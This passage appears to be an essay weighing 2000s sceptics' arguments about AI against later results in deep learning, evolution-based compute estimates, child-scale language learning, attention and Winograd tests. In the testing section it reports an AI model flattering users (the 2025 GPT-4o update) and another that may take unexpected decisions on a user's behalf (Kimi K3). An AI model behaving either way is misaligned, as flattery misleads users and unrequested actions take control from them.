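A better reason for pessimism in 2006, which Kassan didn't mention, was that most machine learning researchers had given up on networks with many layers. According to Bengio and LeCun, the vast majority of research used a single middle layer, because networks with more than two or three layers were so hard to train. In September 2006, LeCun's *Energy-Based Models* listed training deep networks as one of the two big problems in machine learning.

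Part of the difficulty lies in how training works. For every weight, the computer needs to know how much a small change would raise or lower the error. This number is the weight's *gradient*. To find it for a weight in an early layer, the computer starts at the output and works backwards, multiplying by a weight and by the slope of the function *f* at each layer it passes. The usual *f* was an S-shaped curve:

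*f*(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*z*), with slope *f*(*z*) × (1 − *f*(*z*))

The slope is never more than ¼, so if the weights are around 1, the gradient shrinks to at most a quarter of its size at every layer. After two layers it is at most a sixteenth, which is manageable, but after ten it is less than a millionth. Researchers call this the *vanishing gradient*. The last layers learn while the first ones hardly change, so the later layers have to work with features that are still almost random. Much larger weights can cause the opposite problem. If each layer doubles the gradient, ten layers multiply it by 1,024, and a single training step can wreck the network.

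The other worry was *local minima*. A network's error can be pictured as the height of a landscape, with the network's parameters as the position on the map. Training moves downhill and may stop in a hollow far from the lowest point. For a support-vector machine, the landscape is a simple bowl, so every downhill path provably leads to the bottom. In *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (December 2007), LeCun joked that the field was suffering from an epidemic of insisting on such bowls.

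LeCun argued that local minima were mostly harmless. If two units in a middle layer swap all their weights, the network behaves exactly as before but has a different arrangement of weights. A layer of 64 units can be shuffled in about 10⁸⁹ ways, so every good solution has at least that many equally good copies, and it doesn't matter which one training finds. He added that training was unreliable mainly when a network was barely large enough for its task, and that it gave very consistent results when the network was much larger than necessary. As for the missing proofs, he told the audience that when theory and evidence disagree, the theory is wrong. Some people apparently suspected that only LeCun could get these networks to work, so on one slide he cited Mike O'Neill, a programmer who had published his own.

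Using many layers was also worth the trouble. Deciding whether an odd number of 20 switches are on takes 19 simple comparisons, if they are arranged in a chain or tree so that later ones build on earlier ones. A two-layer circuit that lists every odd pattern separately needs 524,288 entries. Bengio and LeCun thought that seeing and understanding language were more like this task than like those a shallow method could handle. Borrowing from Geoffrey Hinton, they called it "defeatism" to design features by hand for every new task and "denial" to insist that existing shallow methods could learn anything.

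Hinton had offered a way round the training problem in 2006. His method first trained the layers one at a time on unlabelled examples. The first layer learned to turn each input into features from which the computer could roughly reconstruct the input. The second layer then did the same with those features, and so on. Ordinary training with labelled examples then adjusted the whole stack, which now started from useful features instead of random ones. LeCun's slides report an error rate of 0.95 per cent for this method on a standard test of handwritten digits, against 1.4 per cent for a support-vector machine and 1.53 per cent for an ordinary network. *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009) reports that such methods had beaten the best earlier results in some areas.

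### What settled the doubt

Hinton's method revived interest in deep networks, but researchers soon trained most of them without it. The network that won the 2012 image contest started from random weights and learned only from labelled photographs. It had far more photographs to learn from than earlier networks, and graphics cards fast enough to process them.

Its *f*, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, helped too. For positive numbers the slope is exactly 1, so this factor no longer shrinks the gradient. Researchers learned to choose the random starting weights so that signals neither faded nor exploded on their way through. In 2015 a team at Microsoft let each block of layers add its result to its input instead of replacing it:

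output = *x* + *g*(*x*)

The slope of this is 1 plus the slope of *g*, so the gradient always has a path along which it doesn't shrink. The team trained a 152-layer network that won that year's contest. Kimi K3 uses a refinement of the same idea, in which later layers draw selectively on earlier results.

Bad local minima turned out to be rare in large networks, as LeCun had said. One reason may be that the error has to rise in every direction from a local minimum, and with millions of parameters there is nearly always some direction in which it falls. Researchers still lack a complete theory of why training works so well.

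Some people who expected powerful AI also thought this could not happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned throughout the 2000s that machines might become clever enough to endanger humanity, scorned people who admired neural networks because nobody knew how they solved problems. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he argued that ignorance of how a network works can't be what makes it work, and that builders of AI should understand what they are building. The first point is correct, but researchers understood the training procedure well enough to use it without understanding what the trained network had learned.

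### "Hopeful speculation"

Some enthusiasts thought intelligence would emerge by itself once a system was large or complex enough. Kassan called this "nothing but hopeful speculation". A human cortex has about as many neurons as three million cockroach brains, but he wrote that putting three million cockroaches together just gives you a large colony of cockroaches. Several animals that can't talk have brains at least as large as ours.

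He was right that size alone is not enough. A network with 2.8 trillion random weights produces gibberish. But a larger network given the same training can do things that a smaller one cannot. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described eight versions of GPT-3, with much the same design and trained on the same amount of text. The version with 13 billion parameters got about half of the two-digit additions right and less than a tenth of the three-digit ones. The version with 175 billion parameters got all of the two-digit additions right and 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. The developers had not given it rules for arithmetic.

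Part of that jump comes from the scoring, though the improvement is real. A sum with one wrong digit counts as wrong, so steady improvement on single digits produces a sudden improvement on whole sums, much as it did with Asirra's twelve photographs. In 2006 there was little evidence for any of this, so "speculation" was a fair word, but Kassan was wrong to treat an untested idea as a refuted one.

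### Fifty years after the Wright brothers

Kassan ended by comparing AI with aviation. Fifty years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, pilots had fought in two world wars and broken the sound barrier, and airlines were carrying passengers all over the world. He argued that more than fifty years of AI had produced only "promises and failures".

Kassan counted aviation from its first success but AI from its first research proposal, so the two periods start at different points. When Skeptic reposted the essay in 2011, a reader named Davide Pintus objected that people had pursued flight for centuries too. George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aeroplane in 1799, and fifty years later he had got as far as a glider that carried a boy a few yards. Fifty years of disappointment are weak evidence of how far away success is. AI had also produced working systems, such as the cheque readers.

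Enthusiasts had long used aviation to argue the opposite, since the Wrights succeeded without copying birds. That is closer to what happened in AI, although engineers took some hints from nature. LeCun and colleagues traced the small filters in their network partly to the discovery that cells in a cat's visual system each respond to edges in one small part of the scene. This was a general idea about layout and required none of the chemistry that Kassan thought essential.

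A later article in the same magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Simulation, Not Synthesis*, granted that AI had "finally produced some impressive results" but made a new distinction. Artificial light is real light, whereas artificial grass only resembles grass, and the article put AI in the second category. That distinction may matter for whether machines have minds, but it matters less for what they can do, because an imitation can still serve the same purpose, as artificial grass does on a football field.

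Kassan's premise is *partly true*. The brain was too complex to model, but the fifty years had not been a complete failure. The conclusion is also *partly true*, because it is false for the use of ordinary language but so far true for human-level intelligence in everything.

### Testing and repair

Kassan's argument about testing has held up better than his arithmetic, although he overstated it. He pointed out that even an 8-by-8 grid of black or white squares can form 2⁶⁴ patterns, about 18 billion billion. Nobody can try them all, so he concluded that testing a neural network was impossible.

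By that standard nobody can test a pocket calculator. Two whole numbers of 32 binary digits each can also form 2⁶⁴ pairs. Testers try a sample, and for a sample of *n* random cases with an error rate *p* the margin of uncertainty is about

± 2 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs. LeNet-5 misread 0.8 per cent of 10,000 test digits, so its true error rate on similar digits was probably between 0.6 and 1 per cent.

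Kassan had a point, because the estimate covers only inputs like those in the sample. It gives no assurance about rare situations or attempts to fool the network. An engineer can go further with a calculator and prove from its design that it adds every pair of numbers correctly. Kassan observed that a network has no detailed specification to check it against, only a vague instruction to learn a pattern, and no faulty line of code to correct if it misbehaves.

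OpenAI ran into both problems in April 2025, when it released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Results from the company's routine tests and a small user trial had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. Within days it went back to the previous version, because it had no quick way to remove only the flattery.

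Kassan called what goes on inside a network "untraceable", which is now too strong. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which one of the company's models produced an answer. They found, for instance, that the model selected a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

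Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a known fault of this sort. The company warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it encounters a small problem or an unclear request, because its training concentrated on long and difficult tasks. It advises users who need the model to stay within limits to write stricter instructions. It also recommends against switching to Kimi K3 partway through a session with another model, because the quality of the output may become "highly unstable".

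## Did learning require what evolution had built into people?

Kassan thought that AI required a copy of the brain and that nobody could make one, but Steve Hsu thought copying was the best hope. In his June 2008 blog post *The Singularity, AI and IEEE*, he complained that most estimates of the computing power AI would need include only the computing power to simulate a brain and leave out what it would take to evolve one. He was making the *argument from evolution*, that human abilities rest on hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which engineers would have to repeat or copy.

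Hsu took the argument from Eric Baum, a physicist who had moved into computer science and published *What Is Thought?* in 2004.

### A short program and a long search

Baum started from the machine learning principle that if a short rule fits a great many examples, it will probably fit new ones too, because there are too few short rules for one to fit by luck. A long rule may fit only because it has room to memorise the examples. Baum thought the mind was a short program in this sense, and that evolution had written it in DNA. In a talk on his book *What is Thought?* (Baum, 2004), he called the genome the source code and said that the brain embodies the program that runs.

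The human genome has three billion letters of four kinds, which takes 750 megabytes to store. According to Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, Baum put its effective content at only about 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits. Trying every possible program, shortest first, would never find one that long, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Baum's very rough estimate was that evolution ran through 10³⁵ creatures on the way to human beings. That many trials would cover every program of up to about 115 bits. He therefore imagined a cleverer method, which could find the best program of *n* bits in *n*⁴ trials:

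(8 × 10⁷)⁴ ≈ 4 × 10³¹

Evolution could have carried out a search that large. The fourth power was only a supposition, but it shows how a search could be possible for evolution and still be far beyond an engineer. Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, cited a count of 10⁴⁴ creatures, a billion times higher, and called direct attempts to simulate evolution "hopeless". He also thought there was no hope of writing the program by hand.

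Baum had also tried evolving programs himself, on a puzzle in which a program moves coloured blocks between three columns to match a pattern. The computer scientist Tony Hoare reviewed Baum's book in *Yes we think, but not like a machine does* (Hoare, 2004). According to the review, Baum bred the more successful programs over millions of generations and got nothing like intelligence. Baum then had a thousand small programs bid simulated money for the right to make the next move, and together they learned to solve puzzles with hundreds of blocks. But he had given them a function that counted the blocks already in place, and the results were unimpressive on Rubik's cube, where they had no such help.

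On this view, children learn fast because evolution has already given them most of what they need. Baum wrote that people learning a language mostly learn labels for complicated abilities they already have, or are born ready to acquire. A child who learns the word "cup" can already pick out an object and reach for it, and only needs its name. Hsu said the idea seemed obvious once he had children, who were "not generalized learning engines" but came prepared to recognise faces, use whole numbers and talk.

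Baum was hopeful. Hoare quotes the end of Baum's book, which said that better ways of evolving programs, a head start and faster computers "could well produce thinking machines". Hsu drew a gloomier conclusion. He was confident that the singularity wouldn't happen in his lifetime. He also didn't think a machine would pass a strong version of the Turing test in that time, though he was a little less sure of this.

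### How much computing did evolution do?

Baum counted creatures. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated evolution's work in arithmetic operations, as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals with nervous systems had been alive at any one time, that the average one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, worth 10⁴ operations a second, and that this had gone on for a billion years, or very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds:

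10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

By that figure, Hsu's pessimism was reasonable. In June 2008 the fastest supercomputer could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² in a year. Reaching 10⁴¹ in a year would take 62 doublings of computing power, or more than 120 years at two years per doubling.

The leading companies don't publish how much computing their largest training runs of 2026 used. The research group Epoch AI estimated that one of the largest of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A generous guess for 2026 is about 4 × 10²⁷, assuming a one-gigawatt data centre runs half a million chips for 100 days and each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Cotra's figure for evolution is still more than 20 trillion times larger. Models trained with no more than this 2026 estimate can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems, so AI did not have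 to repeat evolution's computation to do these things.

One reason is that the estimate counts every nervous system. Most of the total comes from worms and other small animals finding food, and evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Each life also gives natural selection very little information, roughly whether the animal bred and how often. Training a neural network gets far more information from each trial. Working backwards from the output gives the gradients of a million weights with about as much computation as three runs of the network, while testing each weight separately would take a million runs.

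Palermo quotes Baum as writing that a network trained only in this way could never discover sex or language, because it cannot change its own learning procedure. That was a fair point, but researchers could change the procedure for the network, and did so when they invented sliding filters and found better starting weights. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that engineers write and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. In that comparison, engineers do evolution's job, but unlike evolution they can plan ahead.

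The figure of 10⁴¹ could also be too low. It leaves out the bodies and surroundings that a simulation would have to include, and Baum had pointed out that simulating each creature's interactions with the world takes a lot of computation. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom added in 2012 that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make such an estimate, so evolution on Earth may have required a great deal of luck that the figure doesn't account for. The figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a safe maximum. Cotra gave it only a tenth of the weight in her forecast.

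### Learning from what minds produce

Hsu considered two routes, repeating evolution and copying the brain. Language models took neither. They learned from what brains had already produced.

A network that has to predict "rolled" in the sentence "He put the marble down on the sloping desk and it rolled off" will do better if its weights capture the fact that round things roll downhill. The network has never seen a marble, but the writer had, using eyes and a brain that evolution took a very long time to produce, and some of the writer's knowledge went into the sentence. Ordinary writing is full of such knowledge, from how objects behave to what people want and how they argue. Photographs contain some too, since a person chose what to point the camera at and often wrote a caption.

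Writing also contains what people have worked out since they evolved. In the 2004 talk, Baum attributed the difference between human and ape thinking largely to "massive programming" that people had built up through language over thousands of years. If he was right, much of what separates us from apes is outside our genes, and a good deal of it is written down.

Baum came close to the method that worked. In the 2008 paper he observed that people can't see how their own mental abilities work, but can say when they use them and give examples. He thought this information would give engineers "a huge jump on evolution", and proposed a design tool in which people would supply the concepts and examples while the computer searched for the code. Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, went further and suggested that the future might be "machine learning guided by human Mechanical Turk workers". Mechanical Turk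 is Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, which the makers of ImageNet were then using to label their photographs. Since the early 2020s, companies have also paid people to rank a language model's answers, and have trained the model to give the kind those people prefer.

Hsu's 2008 post said the best hope was to "cheat by using what nature has already given us", by which he meant emulating the brain as closely as possible. He was right to look for a shortcut, but neither he nor Baum seems to have expected that most of the help would come from plain text that nobody had prepared for a machine.

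For some tasks a machine doesn't need even that. Baum's first project at the company he was starting in 2009 was a world-class Go program. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, after three days of playing against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. Go suits this method because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and can always determine who won. Few tasks outside games and mathematics meet both conditions.

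Hsu also expected machines to reach an animal's level of intelligence before a human's. In a comment under the post, he wrote that the hard work was producing an animal that knew the structure of its world, after which the leap from monkey to human "isn't so hard". Machines came to write essays and proofs without first reaching the monkey's level.

Hsu's premise is *partly true*. Evolution gave brains a great deal, but AI didn't have to replicate the process. His conclusion depends on the word "strong", which he didn't define. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego had people chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, 73 per cent of the time. That meets most people's idea of the Turing test. A strong version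 would presumably be much harder than five minutes with members of the public, and involve hours of questions from experts who know how to spot a machine. By that standard the forecast is *true so far*, though few people would now bet on it holding for the rest of Hsu's life.

Hsu has become much more optimistic about what machines can learn. In an Oxford lecture, *Artificial Intelligence & Large Language Models*, Hsu (2023) said that people could now build machines "probably good enough to learn almost everything that's learnable about our universe".

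### Can anyone learn grammar from what a child hears?

Baum considered language perhaps the best example of an ability that evolution had built in. A 40-year-old can take up cycling or go to medical school, he wrote, but can't pick up a language as effortlessly as a child. Children whose parents speak a *pidgin*, a makeshift mixture of languages, turn it into a complete language. He concluded that children acquire language through a special ability, not general learning.

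Linguists had a more exact argument, which they now call the *poverty of the stimulus*. In 1965 Noam Chomsky argued that the speech a child hears is consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably settle on the same complicated rules. He concluded that children must be born with limits on the grammars they consider.

Questions are a standard example. A child hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" and might conclude that one makes a question by moving the first "is" to the front. But that rule turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the main clause's "is", so it depends on sentence structure rather than word order. Small children seem to hear few sentences for which the two rules give different results, but they rarely make the mistake.

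Large language models have no grammar built in, yet they write grammatical English, so a learner can get grammar from text alone if there is enough of it. But Chomsky's argument was about the amount and kind of language a child gets, so the relevant test is a model trained on no more than that.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the best of these small models in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are missing" and "The keys is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

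| | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-2 design, trained on 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 100 million words | 86% |
| One person | about 90% |
| Twenty people's answers combined | 96% |

GPT-BERT does well partly because it is trained to fill in missing words as well as to predict the next one. Training on ten times as much text raised scores by only five percentage points, so the models learn most of this grammar from their first ten million words.

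They do much worse on the constructions that linguists cite in the argument. On a test of these constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on ten million words got 65 per cent right, and it did hardly better than chance on forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children also failed to follow the rule based on sentence structure.

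Several researchers have said that language models refute Chomsky. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because models trained on about as many words as a child encounters don't reach a human level. They add that these failures don't prove the need for an inborn grammar either, which seems right, because a better general learner might succeed where these designs fail. Wilcox (2025) and fellow organisers of a contest for small models put more weight on the successes. They conclude that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning.

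### How many words does a learner need?

Children hear about 50 million words by the age of five, according to Bazin and colleagues, or about 27,000 a day. The organisers of the BabyLM contest compare figures like this with the training data of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. It was trained on 1.4 trillion words, well over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, or perhaps 27 trillion words. A child hearing 27,000 words a day would need 2.7 million years to hear that many.

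The argument from evolution has held up best on how much data learning requires. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the contest's first round, reports that language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much language as a child and still do worse than people on many tests.

The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen3, which learned over a hundred languages, along with law, chemistry and programming. The gap is much smaller for basic grammar alone. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on at most 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But on a test of everyday knowledge, the small models scored only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also don't learn to pick up a new task from a few examples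 in the prompt, which seems to require training on billions of words.

Children get more than words. They see a cup, drop it and hear what their parents say about it. BabyLM's organisers tried to allow for this by letting entrants add captioned pictures or use a larger model as a teacher. According to Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, no entry with pictures beat the organisers' own models, and no entry with a teacher beat the best text-only entry. This is only weak evidence against the idea that richer input helps, since very few teams tried pictures, and a captioned picture provides much less than seeing and handling an object.

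Making the text more childlike didn't help much either. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children. The contest also lets a model go through its text up to ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

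Baum would reply that a child does not start from nothing, so a fair count would include what evolution had already learned. But the genome holds only 750 megabytes, less than a millionth of the petabyte that Aamodt and Wang guessed a brain could store, so most of what an adult knows has to come from experience. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* presents the view that the mind comes mainly from one general learning mechanism, with few specialised parts supplied by the genes. Evolution would still have had to find a good learning mechanism, though, and a few megabytes could describe it. Nobody yet knows what those megabytes contain or how to give a machine the same advantage.

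Progress in the contest has been slow. In the 2025 round, the best new entry in the 100-million-word category scored 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 reached by the best model built to the previous winner's design. In the ten-million-word category, the best new entry led by one point. For the 2026 round, the organisers added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. The model in *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) ranked first in that category when it was submitted, 11 points above its starting point. Much of the improvement came from using a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. The small model stayed within its 100 million words, but the larger model that prepared them had been trained on far more words than any child will ever hear.

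## Did finding the right memory at the right moment require a brain or a body?

A learner needs to recall the right piece of knowledge when it matters, and some sceptics in 2007 thought brains had a way of doing this that computers lacked. Chris Chatham's list of ten differences between brains and computers, which appeared on a science blog that March, includes four about memory. Chatham wrote that brains find a memory by its content, while computers use its address, and that human short-term memory works differently from RAM, a computer's working memory. The other two were that the same parts of the brain store and process information, so recalling a memory changes it, and that people rely on their surroundings for much of their memory. Chatham concluded only that such differences might be crucial to building AI, not that AI was impossible.

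### Searching by content

A computer's memory is like a row of numbered lockers, and a program needs a locker's number to get what is inside. In a brain, Chatham wrote, one idea activates related ones, so "fox" may bring to mind other clever animals, or people hunting on horseback. A few cues can bring back a whole memory, as if the brain had a "built-in Google". This is called *content-addressable memory*.

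Chatham added that computers can do something similar by searching a huge index, roughly as Google does. That concession turned out to matter more than the difference. Chips in 2026 still fetch everything by address, but the language models that run on them search by content, so the difference was in software.

The models do this with an operation called *attention*. It is the core of the *transformer*, a type of neural network that Google researchers described in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers. The *query* represents the kind of information to look for in other words, the *key* represents the kind of information the word can provide, and the *value* holds that information. Training sets the weights that produce these lists.

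The network compares one word's query *q* with the key *k* of every stored word, and gives each stored word a share of the result:

share of word *i* = *e*^(*q*·*k*ᵢ ÷ √*d*) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity for all stored words)

result = share₁ × *v*₁ + share₂ × *v*₂ + share₃ × *v*₃ + …

Here *q*·*k* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, so a larger total means a better match. The *v*'s are the values, and *d* is how many numbers each query or key contains. Dividing by √*d* stops long lists from producing huge totals. Raising *e* to the result makes every share positive and strongly favours the best match.

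When the network reaches "hungry" in the sentence "The cat took the fish from the plate because it was hungry", it has to identify what was hungry. Suppose each list has four numbers, so √*d* is 2, and the query for "hungry" is (4, −2, 0, 0), which in effect searches for something that is alive and isn't food.

| Stored word | Key | Match with the query | Match ÷ 2 | *e* to that power | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
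| cat | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 84% |
| fish | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −2 | −1 | 0.37 | 4% |
| plate | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 11% |

The network adds up the three values in these proportions and passes the result to the next layer, so its numbers for "hungry" now contain information mostly about the cat. In a real model, the lists are much longer, the numbers rarely have such clear meanings, and each layer runs many of these searches in parallel.

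The result doesn't depend on which locker holds the cat's key. The computer still fetches each key by its address, but it fetches them all and compares each one with the query. For a 1,000-word text, matching each word's query against its own key and the keys of the words before it takes about 500,000 comparisons, which a graphics card can do in a fraction of a second.

The idea of finding a memory from part of its content was at least 25 years old by 2007. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a neural network that stores patterns of +1s and −1s in its weights. Given a damaged pattern, the network changes the wrong entries step by step until, under the right conditions, it settles on the closest stored pattern. Sceptics knew about such work. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 paper by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, opened with a remark by two psychologists that information is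 better thought of as "evoked" than "found".

Hopfield's network can store only about 0.138 patterns per unit if small errors are acceptable, or roughly 14 patterns for 100 units, according to *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020). A 2017 version could in theory store 2⁵⁰ patterns with 100 units, about a million billion, but the cue would have to be almost perfect. Ramsauer and colleagues extended that version from patterns of +1s and −1s to patterns of any numbers, and proved that its rule for retrieving a memory is the attention formula, apart from the weights that a transformer uses to produce its queries, keys and values. When the stored patterns differ enough, a single step usually retrieves the right one.

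The transformer's designers were trying to improve translation, and the proof connecting its attention mechanism to Hopfield networks came three years later. Hopfield was thinking about brains, but the engineers who made content-addressable memory work on a large scale did so without modelling a brain.

Chatham's other points about memory have held up unevenly. He wrote that human short-term memory seems to hold only pointers to long-term memory, and that its capacity varies with expertise. A language model's nearest equivalent is its *context window*, which holds the full text the model can take in at once, up to a fixed maximum. But a word in the window also works somewhat like a pointer, since "Paris" in a question brings up facts about Paris stored in the model's weights during training.

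A neural network also has no clear division between storage and processing, because it computes answers with the same weights that hold what it has learned. Computing an answer doesn't change those weights, whereas in a brain, according to Chatham, recalling a memory slightly alters it each time, usually making it stronger but sometimes less accurate.

Chatham's premise is *true*. The conclusion, that building AI might depend on appreciating such differences, is *partly true*. Search by content became central to language models, but nobody had to build it into the hardware or learn it from neuroscience.

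### Which facts matter?

Comparing a query with a thousand keys helps only if the query specifies the right thing. The deeper objection was that a program could never determine what to look for.

Kassan illustrated the problem in 2006 with a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence", "they" means the group. With "feared" instead of "advocated", it means the committee. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know something about committees, parades and violence. Kassan thought a program would need a "knowledge base" of such facts, and that the knowledge required was potentially unlimited. He also saw a vicious circle, in which a program must work out a sentence's grammar to find its meaning but needs the meaning to work out the grammar.

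His other example was a young man who asks a young woman to dinner. The invitation might mean that he wants a meal or that he is desperate for love, and telling which might require knowing his entire life. But a person who overheard the invitation would be no better able to tell than a machine.

In the 2007 paper, Dreyfus argued that a knowledge base wouldn't help because the real difficulty was finding the relevant facts, not storing millions of them. When something in the world changes, a program has to determine which of its facts might now be wrong and which ones bear on what it is doing. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, had suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. But the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would require another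 description listing the signs of a party, and so on without end.

Dreyfus then turned to programs that did without such descriptions. Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, had built robots that kept checking their sensors and had no internal model of the world that could go out of date. Phil Agre and David Chapman had written Pengi, which played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi responded to a block according to its role at that moment, for instance by kicking one that came close. Dreyfus saw some merit in both projects, but thought they avoided the problem. The designers had settled in advance everything that could be relevant, and neither the robots nor Pengi learned.

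In Dreyfus's account, people avoid the problem because experience changes how things look to them. Someone who knows a city sees which way to turn without consulting a list of facts about its streets. When a response works out badly, the learner begins to tell apart situations that used to seem alike. What stands out to people also depends on their needs, their interests and what their bodies can do. He concluded that a machine could find the same things relevant only if it had a body and needs very much like ours. This is the *argument from the body*, which holds that understanding depends on having a body and living among things, so a program without a body cannot understand.

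Most of these steps are correct. Nobody ever solved the problem by listing facts and writing rules for choosing among them, and Brooks's robots responded only to what their designers had provided for. But the last step was a mistake, because ruling out two kinds of program and describing how people manage, as Dreyfus had done, didn't show that every other kind of program would fail.

As a network learns to predict text, giving the wrong words a large share of its attention makes its predictions worse, and training then adjusts the weights that produced the queries and keys. Over billions of examples, the network learns to distinguish situations more and more finely, somewhat like Dreyfus's learner. It does this without a list of facts and rules for picking from it, or a fixed set of reactions. The corrections come from text instead of the network's own successes and failures in the world,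 but the people who wrote the text had bodies and needs, and they mostly wrote about what mattered to them.

The network avoids Minsky's endless series of descriptions because it doesn't have to identify the situation before it starts. Each layer revises the numbers for every word using the other words, so the network refines its interpretation of the parade, the permit and "they" at the same time, which also avoids Kassan's circle.

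The frame problem was daunting partly because checking everything one knows seemed hopelessly slow. Attention does check everything in the context window, but each check takes only a little arithmetic, and by the late 2010s computers were fast enough to do enormous numbers of them.

The network probably got its sense of relevance from creatures with bodies, as a defender of Dreyfus could point out. But a defender who makes this argument accepts that a program without a body can have a sense of relevance.

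### A test made of pronouns

Sentences like the one about the parade permit became a formal test. Hector Levesque, an AI researcher in Toronto, proposed the *Winograd Schema Challenge* in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history, and several of these researchers had helped to run the challenge.

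Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes which noun a pronoun refers to. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large". Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. The program sees one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" will be right only half the time. People score about 95 per cent.

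Levesque also tried to exclude sentences that could be solved without understanding. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were pregnant would be unsuitable, since pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racing car that was going fast would also be unsuitable, because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Writing good pairs was difficult. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the first collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day, and could produce about three pairs an hour.

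| Date | Score |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | 58% on 60 pronoun problems, by the best of six entries in the only contest ever held |
| 2018 | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | 90.1% |

The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), which describes it as the first score better than chance on the original sentences. Most of the 2016 entrants had relied on hand-coded knowledge that covered the published examples but was useless on new ones. The 2019 systems were neural networks trained on large amounts of text and then on similar problems. Nobody had entered facts about committees by hand, as Cyc's staff would have done. Thirteen years after Kassan's article, programs could resolve his kind of sentence nearly as well as people.

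Their scores don't show whether they understood the sentences. Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told the organisers that a smart graduate student could probably crack it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he raised the score to 72.5 per cent.

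Critics found two faults in the test. In 37 of the 273 standard sentences, word associations gave away the answer. For example, one describes a tree that crashed through a roof and asks what the owner needs to get repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. Many of the sentences had also been on the web for years. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a count that found 58 per cent of the sentences in one widely used collection of training text.

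WinoGrande, a larger test with about 44,000 problems and a filter to remove easy clues, was meant to fix this. People score 94 per cent on it, and GPT-4 scored 87.5 in 2023. When Gevers and colleagues reworded its sentences so that the missing word came last, every model they tried did worse. The largest version of Llama 2 dropped from 78 to 70 per cent. Memorised answers explained little of this. But the rewording also changed how the score was calculated, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with understanding, and all of these models are now old.

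*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares language models that do well on Winograd's sentences with programs designed to interpret pronouns in ordinary text. A hybrid of the two was more accurate in most cases, so the specialized programs evidently still added something the language models lacked.

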